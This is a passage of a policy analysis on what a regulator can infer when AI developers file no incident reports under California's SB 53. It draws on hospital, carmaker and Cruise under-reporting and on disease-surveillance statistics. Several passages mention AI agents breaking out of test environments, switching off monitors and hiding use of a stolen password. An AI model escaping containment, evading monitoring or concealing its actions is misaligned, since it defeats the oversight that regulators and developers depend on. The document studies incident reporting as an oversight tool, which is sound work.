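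The law also has a gap much like the one SB 53 leaves for undiscovered incidents. It requires hospitals to report the serious reactions they have documented but doesn't require anyone to document them, as the physician Corinne Hohl pointed out (summarized in RAPS, 2015).

### Honda and Fiat Chrysler

A carmaker usually learns of a death or injury when someone sends it a claim, so it seldom has trouble finding incidents. Since 2003, large carmakers in the United States have had to list these claims in quarterly "early warning" reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Congress required the reports so that the agency would notice dangerous defects sooner.

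Honda admitted in November 2014 that it had left 1,729 claims and notices of death or injury out of its reports to NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, according to Reuters' *Honda admits under-reporting serious U.S. accidents since 2003* (2014). The omissions ran from July 2003 to June 2014, at about three a week. Eight concerned ruptured Takata airbag inflators, which had killed one person and injured seven. Honda later told NHTSA about those eight in recall notices.

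According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement Honda signed that December, Honda's system left out some claims because staff hadn't properly entered the dates the claims arrived, and coding faults removed others. These were filing failures, since Honda had the claims and never decided to exclude them. Honda had also read "notice received by a manufacturer" as excluding certain documents from third parties, which was a failure of judgment.

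Honda called the data-entry and programming errors inadvertent. But its own audit also found that the company did not fully investigate possible discrepancies until some time after it first became aware of them, and that delay is harder to excuse as an honest mistake.

Honda paid $70 million in two equal penalties, one for failing to report deaths and injuries and the other for failing to report warranty claims and similar information. The U.S. Department of Transportation said each was the maximum Congress allowed. The first penalty comes to about $20,000 for each unreported death or injury claim.

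#### How the gap came to light

Honda sent NHTSA a report every quarter, but a report doesn't show which incidents were left out of it. One way to detect omissions is to compare a company's reports with those of other companies. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, compared Honda's reports with GM's and Toyota's and told NHTSA that the comparison suggested systematic under-reporting, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Center for Auto Safety Calls for Criminal Investigation of Honda*.

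Accounts differ on what prompted the audit. The Truth About Cars' *Honda Admits Underreporting US Death, Injury Claims Since 2003* (2014) says the audit followed the group's accusation that Honda had failed to report two Takata cases. Automotive Fleet says NHTSA ordered it after the Takata investigation raised questions about Honda's compliance. In both accounts, someone already knew about Takata incidents and could check whether Honda had reported them.

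A low count alone wouldn't have proved that Honda was underreporting, since it might have had fewer cars on the road or safer ones, but it gave NHTSA a reason to examine Honda's reporting.

The Center for Auto Safety also complained that NHTSA had received 51 death reports from GM but failed to use them to spot the company's faulty ignition switches.

In July 2015, NHTSA told Fiat Chrysler about an apparent discrepancy in its early warning reports. The company investigated and found that it too had under-reported deaths and injuries, going back to 2003. NHTSA attributed this to problems in the company's electronic reporting system, including faulty coding and a failure to account for changes in brand names. In December, NHTSA announced another $70 million penalty.

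Honda's penalty had been national news for more than six months when NHTSA contacted Fiat Chrysler. Any carmaker could have taken the penalty as a reason to check its own database. Anthropic, by contrast, began searching its test records within two days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face.

### Cruise

Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, filed a report on time but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

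Cruise's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging. In meetings with officials, its staff tried to play a video of the whole event but didn't describe what happened after the first impact. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had meant to let the video show what happened rather than describe it themselves, and that internet problems had interrupted the video in some of those meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

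The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned the following month. Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case. In the criminal case, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

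The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, a trivial amount next to the loss of the permits.

Cruise found the event and judged it reportable, but filed an incomplete report. Someone who checked only whether Cruise had met its deadline would have found nothing wrong. An AI developer could likewise report that an agent escaped a test environment but leave out that the agent had switched off its monitoring.

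### Do more reports mean better safety?

In 1996, the organizational researcher Amy Edmondson published *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a study of eight nursing units in two hospitals. Investigators had spent six months looking for medication errors by reviewing charts and talking to staff, and Edmondson surveyed the units about leadership and teamwork. The better-run units had more detected errors, though she had expected them to have fewer. The highest detected error rate was roughly ten times the lowest.

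A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed staff. The units where people spoke openly about mistakes had high detected error rates, while nurses in some of the other units feared blame. Edmondson concluded that the open units probably had higher rates because staff were more willing to reveal errors, not because they made more.

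That is a plausible reading, but eight units is a small sample, and the investigators relied partly on what nurses told them. The study therefore has no error count that doesn't depend on how open staff were about mistakes. It shows that a good team can have a high count, but not that the good teams harmed fewer patients.

A larger test later became possible in England because hospitals there sent incident reports to a single national system. *Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting and Relationship to Safety and Quality Data in Acute Hospitals* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) found that hospitals with higher reporting rates tended to have staff who felt more encouraged to report and better ratings for managing risk. It found no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates.

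*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell and colleagues, 2015) examined nearly 5.9 million reports from a decade. It found no significant link between how much hospitals reported and their death rates or patient satisfaction, though hospitals that reported more faced fewer legal claims. Death rates are a blunt measure of safety, because most hospital deaths result from the patient's illness, and about 70% of the reported incidents had caused no harm. Reporting could therefore make hospitals safer with an effect on death rates that is easily too small to detect.

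The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that the hospital with the most reports is the most dangerous, but too weak to conclude that a hospital with few reports must be hiding something. In HHS OIG's 2012 interviews, ten administrators said their data could be hard to interpret because, when reports of an event went up, they couldn't always tell whether it was happening more often or staff were reporting it better.

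### What carries over to AI developers

Most of the failures above did not require bad faith. Nurses thought an infection was routine, doctors were busy, and a date field was blank. An AI regulator should therefore expect some reports to go missing even from developers that intend to comply.

The percentages don't apply directly to frontier AI developers. A hospital's reports depend on thousands of people with other work to do, many of whom don't know the rules. A frontier developer has lawyers who know the reporting law well, and the incidents it must report are far more serious than most drug reactions, so its r could be much higher than a hospital's.

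A developer's r could also be much lower, because the same few people and software handle every report. Good and bad reporting habits average out across many hospitals, but at Honda a single weakness in the database affected claims for eleven years. If a regulator assumes that r is about 0.5 for each of five developers, it may actually be 0.9 at two of them and 0.2 at the other three. Silence from the first two would then be stronger evidence that no incidents occurred than silence from the other three.

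Comparing companies is also harder when reports are rare. If a carmaker should file 200 claims a year and files only 80, chance would almost never explain the gap. But if an AI developer should file an average of two reports a year, it will have a year with no reports about 14% of the time even if it files all of them, and about 45% of the time if it files only 40% of them. One year without a report therefore does little to show whether a developer is reporting everything it should.

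| Industry | Step that mainly failed | What exposed the gap | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Finding in 2012; judging and filing also in 2025 | Physicians' review of patients' charts | Logs of what models did, which the developer keeps |
| Medicines | Judging and filing | Researchers' intensive searches for reactions | A search of all transcripts from a period |
| Honda | Filing, and some judging | Known Takata cases and rivals' filings | Victims' accounts and a handful of rivals' reports |
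| Fiat Chrysler | Filing | A discrepancy that NHTSA noticed in its reports | A regulator's check of a developer's other filings |
| Cruise | Filing, with the key fact missing | Another government agency | A victim's server logs |

Patients and injured drivers also know that something has happened to them, even if they don't know why. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended adverse event reporting to monitor AI's effects after deployment, when there are users who can complain. But many of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, before there were any users, and the victims often hadn't noticed.

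Chart review works well in hospitals partly because harm there is common. About 27% of the patients in the 2012 study had suffered harm, so a sample of 780 was large enough. Anthropic's July search found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs. A random sample of 780 of those runs would have had about a 3% chance of including any of the six break-ins.

AI developers have one advantage over hospitals because software can search every transcript. HHS OIG needed physicians to review 420 cases, while Anthropic's later search covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. An outside reviewer could attempt the same kind of count if the developer had kept the transcripts and let the reviewer see all of them.

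## How far should a regulator change its estimate when no report arrives?

No outsider has counted AI incidents the way physicians used hospital charts to count harm to patients, so a regulator has to estimate what share of incidents developers report. The absence of reports is evidence that there were no incidents only if the regulator had reason to expect that incidents would be reported. Similarly, a quiet smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no fire, but only if the battery works.

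When no report arrives, the regulator should multiply its odds that an incident occurred by 1 − r, where r is the probability that the developer would have reported one. It should therefore lower its estimate a lot if r is close to 1, and hardly at all if r is close to 0.

Veterinary officials face the same problem when a country that wants to export cattle must show that its herds are free of a disease nobody has detected. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Epidemiologists have worked on it for about four decades, and much of their work also applies to AI incidents.

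### Building the reporting probability

Veterinary epidemiologists' standard method is the scenario tree, which *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* introduced in 2007. The tree lists the events between an infection and its official discovery and gives each a probability. *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation* uses one for a livestock infection in Switzerland and in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where officials wait for the people who look after the animals to report it. An AI regulator waits for developers to report incidents in much the same way.

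Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, give an example of foot-and-mouth disease on small cattle farms in North Africa. An infected animal shows visible signs 95% of the time, the farmer notices 95% of those cases, and the farmer calls a vet for 70% of the cases noticed. The vet always sends a sample, the laboratory always tests it, and the test comes back positive 99% of the time. Multiplying these six probabilities gives a 62.5% chance of detecting an infected animal. If farmers always called the vet, the chance would rise to 89%, while a perfect laboratory test would raise it only to 63%.

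Suppose an AI developer has a 0.6 chance of finding an incident, a 0.5 chance of judging a found incident reportable, and a 0.8 chance of then filing a report. Then r is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. With a 30% prior, 1,000 such developers would divide as follows.

| What happened | Developers | Does the regulator get a report? |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 700 | No |
| Incident, not found | 120 | No |
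| Found, but judged not reportable | 90 | No |
| Judged reportable, but not filed | 18 | No |
| Filed | 72 | Yes |

The regulator hears nothing from 928 developers, and 228 of them had an incident. Silence has lowered its estimate from 30% to about 25%.

Judging matters most here because it is the weakest step. The next table shows what happens if the developer becomes perfect at one step and the others stay the same.

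| Step made perfect | r | Chance of an incident after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 25% |
| Filing | 0.30 | 23% |
| Finding | 0.40 | 20% |
| Judging | 0.48 | 18% |

Since r can't be higher than the chance of passing the weakest step, even a developer that finds every incident and always files would have an r of only 0.5. Fines for late filing would do little for this regulator, because late filing accounts for only 18 of the 228 missing reports.

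The figures have to be conditional, so 0.5 is the share of *found* incidents that the developer judges reportable. This matters because obvious incidents tend to pass every step and obscure ones tend to fail every step. Suppose half of all incidents are obvious and pass each step 90% of the time, while the rest are obscure and pass each step 30% of the time. The average at each step is 60%, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.22. But the true r is 0.38, the average of 0.73 for obvious incidents and 0.03 for obscure ones. Silence from this developer would be decent evidence that no obvious incident happened, but almost no evidence about obscure ones.

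The chance of finding an incident is itself a product of other probabilities. Cameron and colleagues multiply the share of the population under surveillance, the chance that someone examines a given unit in time, and the chance that the examination detects the disease. In their poultry example, a test that detects 95% of infected flocks has only a 0.029% chance of catching the first one, because inspectors sample 100 barns out of 233,770, and only once a week. A developer that reads only a few transcripts is likewise unlikely to catch an incident, however carefully it reads them. The 0.6 above could describe a developer that logs 80% of what its agents do, reviews 90% of the logs in time and recognizes 83% of the incidents in them.

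#### From r to a posterior

The effect of silence also depends on the prior.

| Prior | After silence, if r is 0.1 | If r is 0.5 | If r is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 57% | 43% | 13% |

If r, the probability that an incident would be reported, is only 0.1, the regulator has little reason to change its estimate when no report arrives. A regulator that initially thought an incident more likely than not should consider it fairly unlikely if r is 0.9.

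These figures again assume no false reports. Epidemiologists usually make the same assumption because, as Meletis and colleagues explain, officials investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. An AI regulator could do the same with a report of a doubtful event.

A regulator may have other sources too. Suppose an employee would tell the state about an incident with probability 0.1, and a victim or other outsider would with probability 0.2. If these chances are independent, the probability that the state hears from at least one source rises from 0.24 to 0.45, and silence from all of them lowers a 30% prior to 19%. The chances probably aren't fully independent, since an incident that leaves no trace in the developer's logs is also less likely to reach an employee.

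An absence of reports is stronger evidence against many incidents than against one. If a developer had five incidents in a quarter and each had an independent 24% chance of reaching the regulator, the chance of at least one report would be about 75%. But the chances would not be independent if the developer's lawyers read the law too narrowly, because it would then report none of the five.

### When the reporting channel may be dead

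A regulator may not know whether incident reports would reach it. A developer's lawyers may have interpreted the reporting rule so narrowly that no incident qualifies, or its log search may miss every incident because of a fault, much as coding faults kept some of Honda's claims out of its filings for years. Such problems persist from one quarter to the next.

Suppose there are even odds that the channel works, with an r of 0.8, or is dead, with an r of zero. The chance of an incident is 30% each quarter. A working channel then produces a silent quarter with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, and four in a row with probability 0.76⁴, or about 0.33. A dead channel is certain to be silent. After four silent quarters, the probability that the channel works is

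0.5 × 0.33 / (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 25%.

| Silent quarters so far | Chance that the channel works | Chance of an incident in any one of those quarters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% (prior) |
| 1 | 43% | 20% |
| 2 | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 25% | 24% |
| 8 | 10% | 28% |

The first quarter without a report slightly lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance that an incident occurred. After that the estimate rises again, for earlier quarters as well, because each further silent quarter makes it more likely that the reporting channel has failed. If the regulator knew that r was 0.8, its estimate for each silent quarter would stay at 8%, however long the silence went on.

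For a single quarter, a regulator that is unsure about r can use the average value of r, which is 0.4 here and gives the 20% in the table. Over several quarters the average isn't enough, because each quarter without a report is also evidence about r.

The example holds the developer's safety fixed. Suppose instead that the regulator is also unsure about safety, and that the developer is equally likely to be safe, with a 10% chance of an incident each quarter, or risky, with a 50% chance. After four quarters without a report, the probability that the developer is safe rises from 50% to 60%, while the probability that the channel is dead rises from 50% to 70%. The probability that the developer is safe peaks at about 61% after five quarters and then falls. After twelve quarters it is down to 58%, and the probability that the channel is dead has reached 84%. A long silence can therefore be stronger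 evidence that the reporting channel is dead than that the developer is safe.

This reasoning depends on incidents being fairly common. If the chance of one is 2% a quarter, a working channel would be silent for a whole year about 94% of the time, so a year of silence should lower the regulator's estimate that the channel works only from 50% to 48%. SB 53's definitions are narrow enough that 2% may be closer to the truth than 30% for some developers. If so, a regulator that treated every quiet year as a sign of a broken channel would misjudge a system that was working as intended.

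A single genuine report shows that the reporting channel was working, at least when the developer filed it. In the example, one report during the year would lower the estimate for each quarter without a report from 24% to 8%.

### Choosing inputs when data are thin

The calculations above use invented numbers, and a real regulator would have little data to replace them with. Meletis and colleagues acknowledge an equivalent problem in disease surveillance. When a disease is absent, surveillance data contain only negatives and the occasional false positive, so nobody can learn from them how well the surveillance would catch a real case, and even an elaborate statistical model only reproduces the assumptions that went into it.

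Cameron and colleagues took their figures for North Africa from the general impressions of vets from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia at a workshop. That is a reasonable way to begin, as long as nobody treats the 62.5% as a measurement.

#### Ranges

A range reflects the regulator's uncertainty better than a single value. Suppose the regulator thinks the developer's chance of finding an incident is between 0.4 and 0.8, of judging it reportable between 0.3 and 0.7, and of filing a report between 0.6 and 0.95. Then r, the product of these chances, could be from 0.07 to 0.53, and a 30% prior falls to between 17% and 28%. The three chances are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, so the likely spread is narrower.

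Uncertainty about the prior usually matters more than uncertainty about r. With r fixed at 0.24, a prior between 10% and 50% gives a posterior between 8% and 43%. A regulator with a week to improve its estimate would often do better to study how often incidents happen than how often developers report them. The Governor of California cites dozens of recent escapes, which make a near-zero prior for serious events across the industry hard to defend, although few or none of them may have met the definition in SB 53.

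If every value in the range leads to the same decision, the regulator doesn't need a better estimate.

#### Similar developers

A regulator can also check how many of the incidents it learned about from other sources had already been reported by the developers. Suppose it knows of eight such incidents at similar companies, which had reported two of them. If the regulator began with no view about r, its best estimate is about 0.3, and there is a 90% chance that the true value is between about 0.10 and 0.55. Eight cases are a small sample, but they are enough to rule out a value as high as 0.9.

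The estimate of r is probably too high for incidents that nobody outside saw, since developers have more reason to report what a victim might expose anyway. It also works only if the companies are similar. A regulator shouldn't assign the same r to a developer that searches all its transcripts and one that samples a tenth of them just because they have the same revenue. The hospital figures suggest that r can be as low as 12% to 17% even in organizations that mostly mean to comply.

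#### Writing the assumptions down first

The regulator should record its inputs before the period begins. Otherwise, after the same period without a report, an official who wants to be reassured can set r at 0.9 and report a 4% chance of an incident, while a suspicious colleague can set it at 0.1 and report 28%.

Meletis and colleagues say officials must define in advance what counts as a case, the population, the period, and the "design prevalence", which is the level of disease that surveillance should be able to detect if present. An AI regulator might define a case as a critical safety incident under SB 53, and the population as all of this developer's frontier models, including those still in training or in internal use. The period might be July to September, assessed on November 1 to allow for slow discovery and the 15-day deadline, and the design prevalence might be one incident or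 more. If the regulator instead set the design prevalence at five or more incidents, the same system would have a much higher reporting probability, which a careless reader could mistake for the chance of hearing about a single incident.

A written record also lets the regulator find out that it was wrong. One unreported incident discovered later doesn't refute an r of 0.9, because at that value one incident in ten goes unreported. But if four incidents are discovered independently of whether the developer reported them, and it reported only one, the regulator should drop the assumption. With an r of 0.9, the developer would report one or none of the four less than 1% of the time.

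### Three claims that silence might support

A regulator that has received no reports can conclude that there was no reportable incident, then that nothing serious happened, and finally that the developer is safe. The evidence for each conclusion is weaker than for the one before. The table keeps r at 0.24 and covers one quarter with no reports.

| Claim | Chance that it is false, before | After silence | What the regulator also needs to know |
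|---|---|---|---|
| No reportable incident last quarter | 30% | 25% | The reporting probability |
| No serious event last quarter | 60% | 57% | How many serious events meet the legal definition |
| No reportable incident next quarter | 30% | 29% | Whether the next models and their uses resemble the last |

For the claim about serious events, the table assumes that half of them meet the legal definition, which cuts the chance that a serious event produces a report from 0.24 to 0.12. That share may be too high. Pho reported that California put even the Hugging Face break-in below its threshold. If only one serious event in ten qualified, silence would lower a 60% estimate only to about 59%. More diligent developers wouldn't make silence much more informative, because they can't be expected to report events the law doesn't cover.

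The forecast for next quarter uses the earlier example of safe and risky developers. One quarter without a report lowers the chance that the developer is risky from 50% to 47% and changes the forecast by one percentage point. Even that small change assumes that the developer carries on as before, which AI developers seldom do.

Epidemiologists also calculate future risk separately. A country that was free of a disease last year can import it tomorrow, so they add a probability of introduction for each new period. Meletis and colleagues consider this probability almost impossible to estimate from data because there are too few comparable introductions. At an AI company, the closest equivalent to an imported infection is a new model with abilities that the old one lacked. When METR agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models was low, its main reason was that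 the models weren't yet capable enough, which can change with the next release.

In the findings of *California SB 53*, the legislature says that timely reporting lets the government monitor, assess and respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. A report can warn of such a capability, but a lack of reports is poor evidence that none has emerged.

Officials should also be careful with words like "free" and "safe". European law used to let a country qualify as free of classical scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats that has a long incubation period and no test for living animals. In 2013 the European Commission changed the status to "negligible risk" because, as *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains, freedom from such a disease is difficult to demonstrate. Similarly, a regulator could defend the statement "we estimate a 5% to 20% chance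 of an unreported incident", though it is clumsier than "no incidents".

### Are the inputs only guesses?

A developer's lawyer could fairly object that a posterior calculated from guessed probabilities is also a guess. A figure such as 24.6% in an official memo would look far more reliable than it is.

But a regulator is guessing even if it doesn't write the numbers down. If it closes the file after a quiet year, it is acting as if the prior were low or r were high, and if it opens an investigation, it is acting as if neither were true. Writing the numbers down lets other people see which assumption the decision depends on and dispute it. In the example, the judging step matters more than the filing step, which isn't obvious from the law's deadlines and fines. Different guesses could reverse that order, so the regulator should test several.

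The objection is stronger when a decision depends on a small difference. Inputs this rough don't justify treating a developer at 25% differently from one at 20%. The gap between 4% and 28% is large enough to remain even if the inputs contain considerable error, and it comes from r alone.

### What justifies an inquiry and what justifies a penalty

The other objection is about fairness. A regulator that sees an empty file and concludes there is a 25% chance of an incident may seem to presume guilt, when the developer may simply have obeyed the law.

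Most of the hidden incidents in the example involve no clear breach of the law. Of the 928 silent developers, 700 had no incident and 120 had one that they never found, which SB 53 doesn't require them to report. Another 90 found an incident and wrongly decided that it didn't count, which a court might or might not excuse. Only 18, or about 2%, knew they had to file and didn't. Even if the 90 count as violators, fining a silent developer would punish a company that hadn't broken the law about 88% of the time.

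To justify a penalty, the state should have to show that a particular incident happened, that it met the definition, that the developer discovered it, and that no report arrived by the deadline. The absence of a report proves only the last of these. Evidence for the other three has to come from logs, witnesses, victims or the developer's documents.

Even a high probability that a silent developer had an incident may not be enough to justify a fine. In an American civil case, the state usually has to show that its claim is more likely than not, and the probability for a silent customer of a faulty testing company can reach 65% once two rivals have reported incidents. But courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable on general odds. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a Massachusetts case from 1945, a bus forced a driver off the road at night, and the main evidence against the defendant was that no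 other company was licensed to run a bus route on that street. The court held that this wasn't enough, even if the odds somewhat favored the driver. A regulator that fined a developer because its rivals had incidents would be relying on similar evidence.

An inquiry needs much less, because a question does little harm if nothing is hidden. Meletis and colleagues describe setting the threshold by the "expected cost of error", which is the chance of missing an infection multiplied by the harm that would follow. Suppose a letter to a developer costs the two sides a total of $20,000 in staff time and would reveal a hidden incident one time in five, and that learning of an incident early prevents $2 million of harm on average. The letter is worth sending if the chance of a hidden incident is above 5%, since 0.05 × 0.2 × $2 million is $20,000. At 25%, its expected benefit is $100,000. If r were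 0.9, the chance would be 4%, and the regulator would not need to send the letter.

A regulator needs better grounds for more intrusive steps. A 50-page subpoena might cost a company $1 million to answer, and on the same assumptions, uncovering an incident that way would be worth only $400,000 even if the regulator were certain that one had occurred. The regulator would need a specific reason to think that the subpoena would reveal more than the letter would, such as an employee's complaint or a victim's server logs.

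The state could make an inquiry feel less like an accusation by deciding in advance who gets one. If it sends the same letter to every developer that has filed nothing for a year, the letter implies nothing about any of them, just as a scheduled kitchen inspection doesn't imply that the restaurant is dirty. This fits the "trust but verify" approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe, since the state can check on a company without first suspecting it of lying.

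It is less clear whether California's Office of Emergency Services could insist on an answer. SB 53's reporting section requires the Office to review the reports it receives but has no provision for questioning a developer that has sent none. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, and OpenAI received one in October, but a letter from the attorney general, who can also sue for the penalty, will feel more like an accusation.

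The Governor of California has also proposed a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Such an order should depend on how dangerous the model is at that moment, whether or not its developer has broken any rule. A lack of incident reports can't show that a model is dangerous, but if other evidence shows that it is, the lack of reports gives the state no good reason to wait.

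## What can a regulator do to make silence mean more?

A regulator can raise the reporting probability, r, as well as estimate it. In the earlier example, a developer had a 0.6 chance of finding an incident, a 0.5 chance of judging it reportable and a 0.8 chance of filing. The table shows the effect of improving one step at a time, with the prior kept at 30%. The sizes of the improvements are illustrative.

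| Improvement | r | Chance of an incident after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 25% |
| Finding rises to 0.85 | 0.34 | 22% |
| Judging also rises to 0.8 | 0.54 | 16% |
| Filing also rises to 0.95 | 0.65 | 13% |

Because the three chances multiply, a regulator that works on only one step gains little.

### Finding more incidents

The easiest measure is to ask developers where they looked for incidents. A developer could file a quarterly coverage statement giving the number of times it ran its models, the share of runs it logged, and the share that software or people reviewed. Anthropic's July disclosure came close to this by giving the number of test runs it had searched. A regulator could use these statements to estimate r separately for each developer.

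A coverage figure doesn't show whether reviewers recognize the incidents they see. To measure that, an auditor could plant fake incidents in the logs and count how many the developer catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a developer caught 17 of 20 planted incidents, and the regulator had considered all detection rates equally likely before the test, there would be a 90% chance that the true rate was between about 67% and 93%. This estimate would be too high if the planted incidents were easier to spot than real ones.

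Outside audits can check both the coverage figures and the search. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers. A draft of California's SB 53 would also have required independent audits, starting in 2030, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An auditor can still miss incidents if the developer kept few logs, and may be lenient with a developer that chooses and pays it.

#### Testing companies and victims

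Lawmakers could also require testing companies to report incidents to both the developer and the regulator. European data protection law is a partial model, since it requires a company that handles personal data for a client to tell the client about a breach without undue delay.

A second source of reports can make silence much more informative. Suppose a testing company is involved in half of all incidents and would report half of those, independently of the developer. Then r rises from 0.24 to 0.43, and the estimate after silence falls from 25% to about 20%.

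A Danish tax experiment gives some reason to expect this to work. Henrik Kleven and colleagues' *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) used a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, about half of whom the authorities audited thoroughly. Taxpayers hid almost none of the income that employers or banks also reported to the state, but they hid a substantial share of the income that no one else reported.

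But a testing company can report only what it knows. Irregular learned of its open internet connection from Anthropic, so a duty to report would not have given California any warning before late July. The state would, however, have learned of Google's incidents weeks before the public did, if the duty covered incidents of that kind.

A regulator could require developers to notify the victims they find, as OpenAI did with its 100 notices. A victim could then tell the state through California's portal, which accepts reports from the public. Requiring victims to report would be less useful, because several victims in 2026 hadn't noticed anything.

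### Reducing the room for judgment

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists near misses among the information developers should share with governments, other developers and independent experts. A near-miss rule can name observable events, such as an agent reaching a system outside its test environment or turning off a monitor, so that the developer doesn't have to decide whether the event "materially increased" risk.

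Near misses also help a regulator tell whether the reporting channel works, because they are more common than disasters. If a developer averages eight near misses a year and reports half of them, it will go a full year without a report less than 2% of the time. After a year without reports, a regulator that began with even odds that the channel worked should be almost sure that it didn't. If the regulator could expect reports only of rare incidents, a year without any would barely change its estimate.

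The drawback of a near-miss rule is the volume of reports. California will have to decide which to read first. In their Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues count this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. (One co-author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.) A fixed list will also miss behavior that nobody has seen before, so a near-miss rule should supplement rather than replace the general definition of an incident.

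#### A log of events that didn't qualify

A developer could keep a written log of borderline events, with its reasons for not reporting each one. Similarly, European data protection law already requires companies to document every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report, so that regulators can check their decisions.

A log written at the time of an incident is harder to fake than a memo that lawyers write after a journalist asks about the incident. It also shows the regulator how the developer interprets the definition of a reportable incident. If the log records that an agent hid its use of a stolen password, and the entry is marked "no catastrophic risk", the regulator knows that this developer's silence doesn't rule out such events.

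Some developers will write vague entries or leave events out, particularly if they fear that someone suing them could obtain the log. An auditor can compare a sample of raw alerts with the log to see what is missing.

#### Guidance in advance

California's Office of Emergency Services could publish worked examples of what it considers reportable. In the earlier example of 100 developers, 25 had a bad year but stayed silent because they read the law narrowly. If guidance persuaded 20 of them to report, the chance that a silent developer had a bad year would fall from 33% to 9%.

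Guidance that confirmed the narrow reading would produce fewer reports, but the regulator would at least know which events the absence of reports covered. Lawyers can also argue that any event missing from the guidance's examples is exempt. The Office should therefore state that its examples are incomplete and add to them as new cases arise.

### Making it worthwhile to file

A safe harbor protects a company from some penalties if it reports a problem itself. American pilots have had one for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine or suspend a pilot for an accidental violation that the pilot reported within ten days to a system run by NASA. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

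A safe harbor would lower an AI developer's cost of filing. In the earlier example, if that cost fell from $5 million to $2 million, filing would become worthwhile at losses of $9 million instead of $24 million. The protection should cover mistakes in reporting and leave victims free to sue for their losses. If it covered the harm itself, a developer could escape the consequences of carelessness by filing a report.

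Kolt and colleagues instead propose rewarding developers that contribute safety information by giving only them access to what others contribute. This discourages free-riding, but a developer shut out of the exchange might never learn that its test environment had a dangerous flaw, so urgent warnings should go to every developer.

#### Penalties that match the gain

A fine alone deters concealment only if it exceeds the gain from concealing divided by the chance of exposure. If hiding an incident avoids a launch delay that would cost a developer $50 million, and the chance of exposure is 20%, the fine would have to exceed $250 million, far above SB 53's $1 million maximum.

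A regulator could impose a fine that grows each day an incident goes unreported. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, warns of penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, hiding one incident for a year could cost about $10 million. But a daily fine also makes it more expensive to confess the longer a developer waits, so one that is already three months late may decide to stay quiet. A reduced penalty for late but voluntary reports would help.

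#### Employees who speak up

Employees can raise the chance that an unreported incident is exposed more than any fine can. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids developers to retaliate against them for reporting serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

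In the earlier example, 100 insiders each had a 2% chance of telling an outsider, so the chance of exposure was about 87%. If only 20 of them have protection and the other 80 are a tenth as likely to speak, the chance of exposure falls to about 43%.

California's general whistleblower law narrows the gap, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law. It helps less when a worrying event broke no law, as may be true of much of what went wrong in 2026. SB 53 does not protect contractors, including a testing company's staff, although they may be the first to see an agent escape.

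### Nil returns

A regulator can require nil returns, which are signed periodic statements that there was nothing to report. A developer that hides an incident would then have to make a false claim in writing instead of staying silent, and the state can punish that claim separately.

Requiring developers to file a nil return, a signed statement that they had no incidents to report, helps a regulator in two ways. If a developer files nothing, the violation is visible, so the regulator no longer confuses a developer that forgot to file with one that had nothing to report. The return also needs a particular person's signature, and a manager who would let the deadline for reporting an awkward incident pass may refuse to sign a statement that it never happened.

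American employers already follow a similar rule for workplace injuries. Most firms with more than ten employees must post an annual summary, certified by a company executive, even if every figure on it is zero.

A regulator that requires nil returns would still need to prove what a developer knew. SB 53 already bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption might cover a manager who signed "no incidents" after a poor search. A claim such as "we reviewed every transcript from this quarter" is easier to check, and it is harder to excuse as a good-faith mistake if it turns out to be false.

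#### The crash-reporting order

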